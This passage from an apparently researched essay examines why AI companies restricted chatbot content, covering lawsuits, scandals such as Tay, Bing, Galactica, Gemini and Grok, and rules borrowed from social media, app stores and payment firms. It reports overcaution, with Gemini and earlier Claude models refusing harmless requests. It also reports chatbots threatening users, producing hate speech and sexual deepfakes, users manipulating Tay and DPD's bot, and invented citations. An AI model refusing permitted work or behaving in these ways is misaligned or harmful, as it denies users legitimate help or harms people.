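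Fear of lawsuits is a much stronger explanation after October 2024. Character.AI tightened its rules within days of its first two suits, and OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raines went to court. Both companies' new limits addressed the subject of the suits, the safety of minors and of people at risk of suicide. The suits did not lead these companies to tighten their rules on hate speech or political campaigning, where plaintiffs had no comparable claim. Part of the change is now compulsory, because California and New York require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Firms in those states could not abandon such safeguards even if the lawsuits stopped.

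A firm can also tighten its rules on children without being sued over its chatbot. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages, called them erroneous, and began training its models to avoid such conversations with teenagers.

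## How much did the fear of public embarrassment matter?

Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, before any court or regulator had acted on them. A bad answer can hurt a company even if nobody has grounds to sue. A user posts a screenshot, reporters pick it up, and the public blames the company. Racist jokes and lawful falsehoods attract this kind of attention, so the fear of embarrassment might explain bans that the fear of lawsuits cannot. The dates also fit this explanation better, because the industry's first chatbot scandal came years before OpenAI wrote its first rules.

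### Tay and its successor

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman and learned from the messages people sent it. Users could also tell it to repeat whatever they typed. They soon got Tay to deny the Holocaust, call for lynchings and campaign for Hitler, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* recounts. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack. The computer scientist Kris Hammond said "I can't believe they didn't see this coming" in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016).

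Nine months later, Microsoft released a new chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik. Zo would not discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter, though no law required Microsoft to avoid these subjects. The restrictions covered politics and race, the same topics over which the company had just been humiliated. Few other cases connect a scandal to a content restriction so directly.

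The restriction then embarrassed Microsoft too. In 2017 Zo told a reporter from BuzzFeed News that the Quran was "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion. A year later, Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* described the opposite fault. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically. When she added that it was because she was Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also cut off a user who mentioned a bar mitzvah, but would chat about going to church. Microsoft softened some of these responses soon after Quartz asked about them.

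### Meta's two demonstrations

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public on 5 August 2022. Users had to be adults, accept that it might make offensive statements, and agree not to provoke any. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reports that by the end of the weekend the chatbot was repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Trump had lost the 2020 election. Meta left it online. In an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, called the responses painful but argued that researchers needed public demonstrations to build better systems. She added that users had flagged only 0.11 percent of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate.

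Users flag only some of what offends them, and the true rate of inappropriate messages was probably about ten times the rate they flagged. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that paid workers judged a sample of BlenderBot's messages and found 1.1 percent inappropriate, rising to 2.4 percent in conversations where a filter had flagged many messages. BlenderBot had sent about 2.8 million messages by 17 November in the conversations that users agreed to share. At a rate of 1.1 percent, about 30,000 of them were inappropriate, and any one could have become a news story. A company that wants no such stories has to block whole subjects, as Microsoft did with Zo. Meta instead put up with the bad publicity, kept collecting conversations, and used them to train a better-behaved version, which it presented in June 2023.

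Meta was less patient with Galactica, its model for scientific writing, which it took offline on 17 November after three days. Galactica generated confident summaries that cited non-existent papers under the names of real researchers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, records that one user had it write an encyclopedia entry about an invented paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Scientists complained about Galactica's output and, in the same week, about its filters. Vice reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

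Galactica's reception affected how Meta released its next model more clearly than it affected the content rules. Meta required researchers to apply for access to Llama when it released the model in February 2023. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, explained that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face", according to VentureBeat. Pineau told the outlet that the public had expected a finished product, and that Meta had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use. Somebody leaked Llama within about a week, and Meta's caution was short-lived, since it released Llama's successor for commercial use in July.

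ChatGPT came out thirteen days after Meta withdrew Galactica. Like Galactica, it invented facts, yet it gained an estimated 100 million users in two months. OpenAI had warned of the flaw at launch, and most people were asking for poems and emails, where an invented fact does less damage than in a scientific article. The same fault can therefore harm one product much more than another, depending on what people expect of it. Firms can protect themselves by lowering those expectations with a warning, which is easier than restricting content.

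### Google's hesitation

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try it only in a few structured scenarios. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". According to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2022), Dean said that accuracy mattered most for uses like search, and that bias, toxicity and safety were also paramount for other uses.

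Dean's reasoning is that an equally flawed chatbot would put more at risk for Google than for a startup. The startup has few customers to lose, and even a scandal makes it better known. Google risks losing the trust of billions of people who use its search engine, and search advertising pays for most of what the company does. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* asked whether people would still trust Google's search results if LaMDA began generating hateful misinformation. LeCun made much the same argument about Google and Meta in January 2023, saying that they "both have a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up" (*ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*).

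Dean's remarks are among the most direct evidence that a large AI company held back a chatbot to protect its reputation. Executives whose companies had just fallen behind a startup had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, because it made them look cautious rather than slow. But Dean was speaking to staff who could check much of the story themselves, and Google had indeed kept LaMDA from general release.

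Google held back only briefly. In late January 2023, CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* reported that Google had a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT and had told its LaMDA team in a memo to prioritize this work over other projects. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. It began admitting users in the United States and Britain from a waiting list on 21 March, about three and a half months after Dean spoke.

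Bard still made things up. Google labelled it an experiment, and Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told employees, "Bard is not search", according to Fortune (2023). If users accepted that distinction, Bard's mistakes would do less harm to the search engine. The fear of embarrassment had delayed a release while Google seemed to have little to lose by waiting. Once a rival threatened its main business, that fear affected how Google presented the chatbot but no longer kept it off the market.

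Microsoft's response to public embarrassment changed even more. On 7 February 2023 it opened a preview of a chatbot for its search engine Bing, built on an OpenAI model. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened users, and it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft had withdrawn its earlier chatbot Tay within a day, but it kept the Bing chatbot running. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. It began raising the limits four days later. Microsoft had no revenue at stake in Tay, which was an experiment, but it hoped the Bing chatbot would win it a larger share of search advertising.

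### How embarrassment costs money

The most dramatic figures come from investors' reactions. On 8 February 2023, Reuters pointed out a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in Google's own advertisement for Bard. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8 percent, which took about $100 billion off its market value. But Microsoft had presented the new Bing the day before, so some investors may have sold because Google looked slow, a worry that would push a company to release products sooner. The mistake was also factual, so the fall in shares is weak evidence of how investors react to offensive content. A clearer example came in 2026, when investors' concerns contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop a planned adult mode for ChatGPT.

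Business customers have reputations of their own to protect. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD got its support chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A model's supplier loses a sale when a client does this, which gives suppliers a reason to train models that won't swear at a client's customers.

A public scandal can also lose an AI company government business, though xAI's loss was brief. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". *Wired* reported that the US agency that buys technology for the federal government then dropped xAI from a planned offer to other agencies. But the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the scandal, and the purchasing agency made its own deal with the company about two months later, in September.

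There is less evidence that embarrassment makes it harder for a firm to recruit. CNBC reported that Google employees had used an internal message board to mock the announcement of Bard as "rushed" and "botched", and LeCun's complaint about vitriol suggests that researchers take public attacks personally. Neither shows that anyone resigned or turned down a job because of what a chatbot wrote.

Dean mainly worried that a bad chatbot would damage Google's other products. The best test came in May 2024 in Search, the product Google had wanted to protect, when AI-generated summaries at the top of the results included advice to put glue on pizza. Google limited which searches triggered a summary, but Liz Reid, its head of Search, told staff that it would not hold back AI features over occasional problems, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Google's search revenue kept growing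 that year. The summaries may have reduced users' trust in ways that revenue doesn't measure, but they did not drive users away on the scale that Dean's argument implied.

In most of these cases the loss was real but brief. Managers could not have known that in advance, and even an exaggerated fear can shape a company's rules. By 2024, however, they had seen several companies survive chatbot scandals, so the fear should have influenced their decisions less.

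### What the written policies reveal

Klyman compares how many policies name misinformation with how many name child abuse material, and infers from this that some developers respond more to reputational risk than to harm or liability. Every policy bans illegal content in general, so a failure to name child abuse material proves little. Few things would disgrace an AI company more than a report that its product makes sexual images of children, so even a firm that cared only about its reputation would have a strong reason to name that material. The counts therefore cannot separate concern for reputation from concern about harm or lawsuits. Harassment also has identifiable victims and is sometimes illegal, and it appears in as many policies as misinformation does.

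If companies feared embarrassment, they had more reason to limit what their chatbots said about politics than what customers could use them for, because the public mostly judges a company by what its chatbot writes. So the reputational explanation may still hold even though startups, not the largest companies, banned campaigning in their usage policies, and large brands presumably have the most to lose. In December 2023 Google announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered, "out of an abundance of caution", and by March 2024 the chatbot, now called Gemini, was declining even basic questions about that year's elections. Google may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, but Microsoft had already limited what Zo said about politics, after a scandal and without an election to worry about.

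The fear of embarrassment explains refusals better than it explains contracts. A clause in a usage policy may help a firm in court, but only a model or filter that blocks the answer can prevent a humiliating screenshot. The fear of embarrassment therefore helps explain why firms train their models to decline lawful requests, which the fear of lawsuits gives them little reason to do.

Embarrassment's influence on OpenAI's November 2021 list of prohibitions is harder to judge, because no public document comparable to Dean's remarks shows its managers discussing their reputation when they wrote it. The list covered hate and adult content, the kinds of content that had made Tay notorious, and OpenAI's staff certainly knew about Tay. But it also covered spam and malware, which are dangerous but not especially embarrassing. By Dean's reasoning, a little-known startup should have been bolder than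 Google. OpenAI did release its models to customers while Google kept LaMDA mostly to itself, but OpenAI attached a long list of prohibitions.

### Ridicule for refusing

In February 2024 Google let Gemini generate images of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and the system refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tried to avoid known failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. He said Google had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. He wrote that the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time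 and had begun refusing harmless prompts.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent on 26 February, a loss of roughly $90 billion in market value. Commentators blamed Gemini, though share prices move for many reasons. The fall was close in size to the one that followed Bard's telescope mistake. Google's precautions against one kind of scandal had caused another. It responded to complaints about heavy-handed restriction with an even broader emergency restriction, which it began to lift only in late August.

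By then, people were making fun of chatbots' refusals. That same February, two artists released Goody-2, a parody chatbot that declines every request and explains why answering would be dangerous. Anthropic's models were known for refusing harmless questions, and in March the company admitted that earlier versions of Claude had "often made unnecessary refusals". It presented its new models' lower refusal rate as an improvement.

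Fear of embarrassment leads firms to avoid whatever the public is mocking at the time. After Tay, it led Microsoft towards a chatbot that would not discuss politics. In 2024, it led Google and Anthropic to make their chatbots refuse less. The pressure is uneven because a single shocking reply is easier to share in a screenshot than months of bad advice to a lonely user. Harm from such advice drew much less attention until families went to court.

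The effect of fearing embarrassment also depends on whose opinion a firm cares about. When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. To customers who found other chatbots prudish, refusing to answer made a company look bad, so xAI could win them over by having fewer rules.

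## What did AI firms copy from social media companies?

Some items on OpenAI's November 2021 list, such as harassment, spam and self-harm, are odd for a company whose product writes text on request. They are everyday problems for social networks, where strangers meet and can hurt one another. By 2021, social media companies had spent about fifteen years writing rules about these problems. An AI startup could copy the rules, hire the people who wrote them and pay the same contractors to help apply them.

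### Why platforms removed posts they could have kept

Section 230 protects an American platform whether it deletes an offensive post or leaves it up, so platforms that removed lawful posts did so voluntarily. For *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) asked people who had built the early removal systems why they had done so. The interviewees included Nicole Wong, the lawyer in charge of YouTube's rules after Google bought the site in 2006, and Jud Hoffman and Dave Willner, who developed Facebook's rules.

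All three started from American ideas of free speech. Posts stayed up unless they broke a rule, and some stayed up even then. In December 2006 users uploaded two videos of Saddam Hussein, one of his hanging and one of his corpse. Both violated YouTube's guidelines, but Wong's team kept the hanging video for its historical value. The interviewees also felt responsible for the kind of place their company ran, but Klonick concludes that money was the main reason for removing posts. Platforms sell advertising and earn more the longer people stay. People leave a site that disgusts them, and they may also leave one that deletes too much.

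Hoffman and Willner's own account is some evidence for this commercial explanation, because people who write rules usually like to present them as principled. Klonick's other evidence is the history of Twitter, which once called itself "the free speech wing of the free speech party" and had few rules. In 2014 GamerGate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, turned opinion against the company. The next year Twitter banned revenge porn and the promotion of violence against groups such as religious or ethnic minorities. Many commentators blamed harassment for Twitter's stagnant user numbers, though competition from Instagram and Snapchat may have mattered as much.

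For *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Gillespie interviewed content policy staff and read the guidelines of dozens of platforms. He found similar motives, plus a fear that governments would step in if platforms failed to protect their users. His main claim is that moderation is a large part of what platforms sell, since people could find unsorted material elsewhere on the web. In one of his examples, Friendster, an early social network, deleted the profile of the model Tila Tequila five times over revealing photos, so in 2003 she took her 40,000 followers to the more lenient MySpace and helped it grow. In another, Google, Salesforce and Disney all decided against buying Twitter in 2016, and some financial journalists thought harassment on the site had put them off. Both examples suggest that a platform's rules affect its business, but not that stricter rules always help it.

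### How Facebook's rules grew

When Willner began moderating, Facebook's guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people". Charlotte Willner, who did the same work, remembered her training as little more than "Feel bad? Take it down". This worked while the moderators were young Californian graduates much like the site's users, but it stopped working as Facebook grew abroad and began outsourcing moderation in 2009. One team in India, told to remove anything else that felt sexual, deleted pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

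In 2009 Willner drafted about 15,000 words of rules that replaced feelings with things a moderator could observe. For example, Facebook treated a threat as credible if it specified three of four details: time, place, method and target. The rulebook, which later grew to more than eighty pages, was meant to get the same decision from any moderator anywhere. Developers also need consistent decisions to train a classifier, because software learns little from examples that people have labelled according to mood. AI firms could therefore use the method Facebook had developed to make human judgement uniform.

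### People and categories

Willner himself moved to the AI industry. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's biographical page *Dave Willner* records that he left Facebook in 2013, worked on Airbnb's rules from 2015 to 2021, and then joined OpenAI, first as a consultant and later as its first head of trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces rules on content and conduct. He left that post in July 2023 after a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*, so he must have started around the beginning of 2022. OpenAI had published its nine categories by then. He may have advised on them as a consultant, but the company had been reviewing customers' applications since June 2020, while he was still at Airbnb.

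Ella Irwin ran trust and safety at Twitter until June 2023 and later took a similar job at Stability AI. Google and Meta already ran two of the largest moderation systems in the world, so they did not need to recruit people with this experience from outside.

The categories of banned content are easier to compare. In 2012 a moderator at oDesk, an outsourcing firm, leaked the firm's manual for applying Facebook's rules. Klonick reproduces part of the manual, which approximates Facebook's internal rulebook and sorts forbidden posts under nine headings. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer Says No* lists the eleven headings in OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022. The table compares both sets with OpenAI's November 2021 rules for text.

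| Facebook moderators' manual, 2012 | OpenAI text rules, 2021 | OpenAI image rules, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate content | Hate | Hate |
| Bullying and harassment | Harassment | Harassment |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Self-harm |
| Sex and nudity | Adult content | Adult |
| Credible threats | Violence | Violence |
| Graphic content | – | Shocking |
| Illegal drug use; theft, vandalism and fraud | – | Illegal activity |
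| IP blocks and international compliance (material barred by particular countries' laws) | – | – |
| – | Spam, deception, political content, malware | Spam, deception, political, public and personal health |

Five of the nine text headings and seven of the eleven image headings have a counterpart in Facebook's manual. Counting spam would raise the totals to six and eight, but Facebook handled spam separately, mostly with software. Some of the matches are loose. For example, Facebook looked for credible threats, meaning real plans to hurt someone, while OpenAI's ban on violent images also covered imaginary scenes.

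Similar lists of banned content do not prove that one company copied another. Gillespie found the large platforms' guidelines "strikingly similar" and explained that the platforms faced the same problems, looked to one another for answers, and drew on the same long history of regulating speech. AI firms could have decided to ban hate and pornography without reading Facebook's rules. Wording that suits a social network better than a generator is stronger evidence of copying. Microsoft forbids people to use its Image Creator for "fake accounts and automated inauthentic activity", although an image generator cannot open accounts and can at most supply profile pictures. By 2024 OpenAI forbade customers to use its output to discriminate "based on protected attributes". The oDesk manual had a chart of "Protected Categories", which Klonick compares to the groups protected by the US Civil Rights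 Act of 1964.

The ban on political content has no similar precedent at social media companies. Facebook and Twitter wanted their users to argue about politics, and candidates campaigned on both sites. The closest precedent was Twitter's decision to stop selling political advertisements in 2019. The AI firms that banned political content, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, owned no social media platforms. Google and Meta owned some of the largest and had no such ban.

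### Tools and labour

Facebook had shown that software could learn to spot hate speech if people first labelled enough examples. OpenAI adopted the method and, for a time, used the same contractor, Sama, a San Francisco firm whose staff in Nairobi moderated posts for Facebook. Perrigo (2023) investigated the arrangement for *Time* in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. About three dozen workers formed three teams, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They received the first texts in November 2021, the month OpenAI published its content guidelines.

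The workers and Sama disagree about the conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32–$2 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its overheads. All four workers told Perrigo that the texts had scarred them mentally. The labelling was also hard to do consistently, as it had been at Facebook. One worker, labelling a story in which a rape victim later seems to consent, asked OpenAI whether it counted as sexual violence, but the document contains no reply.

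Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI early, in February 2022, and said the reason was illegal material in a separate project. That month it had delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images for the project, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. The four workers said managers had told them Sama cancelled because *Time* had just exposed the conditions of its Facebook moderators.

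OpenAI confirmed that the labels helped build a detector that became part of ChatGPT, and that they also helped remove toxic text from training data. Social networks have no equivalent of the second use, because they don't choose the text their users learn from.

PhotoDNA, another standard tool, was harder to transfer. Microsoft offers it to other companies for recognising known images of child abuse. It turns a picture grey, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number. Together the numbers form a signature that survives small alterations, so a platform can check every upload, before anyone sees it, against a database of about 720,000 known images. An AI firm can use such matching on its training data and on pictures that users upload. But a newly generated image is not in the database, so catching it requires a classifier that can recognise abuse in new pictures.

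### Strikes, appeals and reports

Social media platforms punished repeated violations more severely than first ones. YouTube's moderators could approve a video, restrict it to adults, remove it, or remove it and issue a strike against the account. Facebook might suspend a user for a day after two removals. OpenAI has a similar procedure, but users can appeal only decisions about their accounts. If ChatGPT declines a request, the user can rephrase it but can't appeal the refusal.

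Public reporting was the social media practice that AI firms copied least. Facebook published its internal rules in April 2018 and in May began publishing counts of the posts it removed under them. Six years later, Klyman found that model developers rarely revealed how they enforced their policies. The platforms had started reporting after years of public anger over what they took down and what they left up, but outsiders can't see what a chatbot refuses or allows in a private conversation.

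Social media platforms also relied on user reports, which chatbot makers can hardly use. Facebook's users reported more than a million items a day, and moderators reviewed most posts only after somebody had complained. Usually, only the person who asked for a chatbot's answer sees it, and someone who requested a cruel joke and got it has no reason to complain. The firm must therefore look for violations itself or prevent them.

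### One joke, two systems

Suppose a man wants a joke that portrays Muslims as terrorists. On Facebook around 2012, he writes the joke and posts it. Software finds no match with known illegal images, so the joke appears at once. It stays up until another user reports it as hate speech, which sends it to a queue for an outsourced moderator in, say, Hyderabad. The rules let users attack a religion but not its followers, so "I hate Islam" stays and "I hate Muslims" goes. The joke attacks the followers, so the moderator removes it, or passes it to a supervisor if in doubt. The man sees a notice the next time he logs in, but he still has the joke and can post it elsewhere.

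If he asks a chatbot for the joke instead, there is no joke to check yet. A classifier may stop his request, but "a joke about Muslims at an airport" contains nothing hateful. The model might then refuse, write the joke he had in mind, or write a harmless one about a lost suitcase. A second classifier can check the answer before he reads it. OpenAI's image system works in similar stages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a monitor then checks both the inputs and the finished picture.

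Facebook decides whether to keep or remove a joke that already exists, while a chatbot's maker decides what kind of joke its product will write and can choose something between compliance and refusal. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a system that rewrites users' requests to fit the rules, partly by removing the names of public figures. This reverses the platforms' rule. Facebook gave public figures less protection than ordinary people, much as American defamation law does, and let an empty threat against Paul McCartney stand. A user's insult to a famous singer is ordinary comment, but a realistic fake picture of the singer can deceive people.

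The two companies also have different evidence of what the user intends. Facebook's moderator can see the finished joke and perhaps the caption, which may show that the user was condemning it. The chatbot's maker sees the request but not what the man will do with the result. He may be a bully, or a novelist who needs dialogue for a bigoted character. Most AI firms let him paste in a hateful joke and ask whether it is offensive, Klyman notes, because their policies restrict what the model generates but not what it assesses.

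Facebook can point to the user who wrote a joke, while a chatbot's maker can say only that the user asked for it. The Decoder's 2022 article *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* observed that OpenAI had accepted responsibility by enforcing its own rules, and would therefore have to define the boundaries of morality and art. Platforms make such choices too, even in advance when they decide which posts to promote, but they are choosing among things other people wrote.

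Some products combine a social network with an AI generator. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a video app, launched in 2025, that has profiles, comments and private messages as well as a video generator. OpenAI faced the same problems as Facebook with the comments and messages, and could use much the same rules.

### How much does copying explain?

Copying explains fairly well which topics AI firms forbade. A small company that needed rules quickly could take categories that others had tested for years, and most of OpenAI's categories have a counterpart at Facebook. Copying explains much less well why AI firms forbade these topics at all, because the platforms' main reason did not apply. The platforms removed hateful posts to keep other users, and therefore advertisers. OpenAI sold access to its models and had no advertisers in 2021, and a hateful joke in a private conversation does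 not drive other users away. OpenAI seems to have recognised that outputs cause offence when they are published, since its sharing policy asked customers to "refrain from sharing outputs that may offend others", but it also restricted what customers could generate.

Gillespie's idea that moderation is part of the product applies more easily. Perrigo writes that GPT-3 was hard to sell because it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. That is a good reason to stop a model from producing slurs nobody asked for, but a weaker reason to refuse an adult who asks for something crude.

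Copying also doesn't explain why the AI firms' rules were so strict. The platforms' lawyers started by presuming that lawful speech should stay up, then made exceptions. The AI firms adopted the exceptions without the presumption. They may have felt freer to do so because refusing a request doesn't delete anyone's words, and users can still write the text themselves. The difference is clearest in the rules on sexual content. Gillespie found that Blogger, Tumblr and Flickr allowed pornography and that many other platforms made exceptions for art and education. OpenAI told DALL·E 2 users to make only "G-rated" images, a term from the American rating for films suitable for small children.

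Social media platforms did not always decide by themselves how much sexual content to allow. In 2010, Gillespie recalls, Apple removed more than 5,000 apps from its App Store for sexual content, and Steve Jobs promised iPad owners "freedom from porn".

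## What do app stores, payment companies and model suppliers demand?

Apple could make that promise because it alone decided which apps an iPad owner could install. An AI firm that offers an iPhone app, takes card payments or builds on another firm's model also depends on gatekeepers, the companies it needs to reach customers or get paid. Gatekeepers can forbid content that the US government could not, and enforce their rules within days. If they demanded the early chatbot restrictions, AI firms had less choice than the word "voluntary" implies.

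### The two app stores

Apple reviews every app and every update before it appears in the App Store. The developer must give reviewers full access, including a demo account if users have to log in. The April 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bans content that is upsetting, "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy". The examples include pornography, realistic violence and mean-spirited comments about religion, race or sexual orientation, though professional satirists are generally exempt.

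Apple also requires apps with user-generated content to have a filter, a way to report offensive material, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. It told one developer, who posted the rejection notice on Apple's forum under the title *Guideline 1.2*, to act on reports within 24 hours by removing the content and ejecting the user responsible. These demands are older than chatbots. The 2014 edition of Apple's *App Store Review Guidelines* already had sections on pornography, personal attacks and objectionable content.

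Reviewing a chatbot is harder than reviewing a game. A reviewer can try only a few prompts, and the model usually runs on the developer's servers, so its behaviour can change after Apple approves the app. In March 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple had held up an update to BlueMail, an email app, because a new feature built on OpenAI's technology might produce content unsuitable for children. Apple wanted a content filter or a minimum age of 17, and approved the update after the developer assured Apple that the feature had filters.

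Google Play, the main store for Android phones, announced a separate policy for AI in October 2023 (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report*, 2023). Google's *AI-Generated Content* requires developers to prevent their apps from generating anything the store already restricts, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google's guidance on the policy gives examples of violations, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, demonstrably false election content, bullying, malicious code, and AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". Google exempts apps that only summarise documents and email apps that suggest drafts.

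Both stores can reject an update, remove an app or close the developer's account. Android Developers Blog (2024) warned makers of AI apps about rejected updates and removal. If an update is rejected, the old version stays available. Removal is more serious because it cuts off new users and future updates, although installed copies usually keep working.

### Tumblr and Parler

Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its store in November 2018, after child sexual abuse images got past the site's filters. Tumblr had always allowed lawful pornography. On 3 December it announced a ban on nearly all adult content, starting 17 December, and the app returned to the store that month. A former Tumblr engineer told Vox that the company had been working on a ban for months because its owner, Verizon, wanted to sell more advertising, so Apple may have affected the timing more than the decision.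 Visits to the site fell by about 30 percent within a few months. Matt Mullenweg, whose company bought Tumblr in 2019, wrote in 2022 that app stores and card companies made it impossible to bring back the old rules.

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, lost access to both major app stores and its web host within days of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google removed its app on 8 January. Apple gave the company 24 hours to produce a moderation plan and removed the app the next day. Amazon then stopped hosting the site, which went offline on 11 January. Parler found another host and reopened its website in February. The app returned to the App Store in May under a compromise. iPhone users could not see posts that Parler had labelled as hate, but visitors to the website could click through a warning to read them. Google readmitted the app in September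 2022.

Parler's compromise suggests that a gatekeeper's rules may restrict only the version of a product that the gatekeeper controls. OpenAI's usage policy, by contrast, applies to ChatGPT on the web as well as on phones.

### Payment companies

Visa and Mastercard usually deal with a website through intermediaries. The site has a contract with a payment processor, which works with a bank that agrees to follow the card network's rules. In December 2020 both networks stopped payments to Pornhub after the *New York Times* reported that the site hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within days Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, about ten million.

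Mastercard then wrote stricter rules, effective October 2021, for all sellers of adult content. Banks must certify that sellers can block and remove illegal material, according to Mastercard's *Protecting our network, protecting you*. Sellers must document the age and identity of everyone who appears in a video or uploads one, review content before publication, and resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual material within seven business days.

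The rules reach small sellers through several intermediaries. Segpay's *Prohibited Content*, the terms of a payment processor for adult sites, also forbids "brand-damaging" content, including text and comments, and threatens fines and account termination. Patreon's *Payment Processors’ Adult/18+ Requirements* tells creators on its membership site to keep participants' consent forms indefinitely in case a payment company asks for them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups led by sex workers asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that the company's policy seriously harms sex workers with no demonstrable benefit.

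Every intermediary has a reason to ban more than the card network requires, because it bears the penalty if it allows something the network prohibits. In July 2025, after a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout, the game store Steam removed many sexual games and banned content that might break its payment companies' rules. Another store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game and that its network allowed lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that processors and banks had cited a Mastercard rule against damage to the brand. These statements could both be true if the processors and banks applied the rule more strictly than Mastercard required.

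AI companies have faced the same pressure. Civitai is a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, many of them pornographic. In April 2025 it banned some extreme material to satisfy payment companies. Its card processor still dropped it in May because it would not serve a site with explicit AI-generated content. That month Civitai also banned models that imitate real people, though payment pressure was probably not the only cause, since the ban also followed a new US law against intimate deepfakes. Civitai kept other adult content and looked for new ways to take payment.

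The card networks designed their rules for filmed performers, and the rules fit generated images poorly. An invented character has no identity document to check, but a fake nude of a real person plainly lacks the consent that Mastercard requires.

### Suppliers of models

A company that builds its product on someone else's model can lose the product as soon as the supplier cuts off access. OpenAI used this power over Latitude, a small company in Utah, before publishing its list of forbidden content. Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which players type what their character does and a model writes what happens next. The game began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Early the next year, while testing a new monitoring system, OpenAI found that some players were generating stories about sex with children, and it told Latitude to act immediately.

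Latitude introduced a filter in late April 2021 and told players that staff might read private stories it flagged. The filter was crude, and players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Many also resented the loss of privacy. Latitude later moved the game to other suppliers' models, and some players left for NovelAI, a rival built on open-weight models. OpenAI could therefore control what its own model wrote for Latitude's players, but could not stop them from switching to another model.

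Cloud companies can impose similar terms. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, with filters for hate, sex, violence and self-harm on by default, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. A host can also cut off a customer entirely, as Amazon did with Parler, though no major chatbot is publicly known to have been removed this way.

Some suppliers enforce much less. When the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested an iPhone app called Uncensored AI in 2026, the app used xAI's Grok model to make a clothed woman appear topless. The developer said he had no idea Grok could produce "such extreme content" and that he had since tightened his own settings. By then xAI had been in the largest dispute yet between an AI firm and an app store.

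### Grok and Apple, January 2026

In December 2025 xAI let users edit images with Grok on X. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the result appeared publicly in the same thread. This reduced making a sexual deepfake to one step. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), it had previously taken four: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private, and posting it somewhere else.

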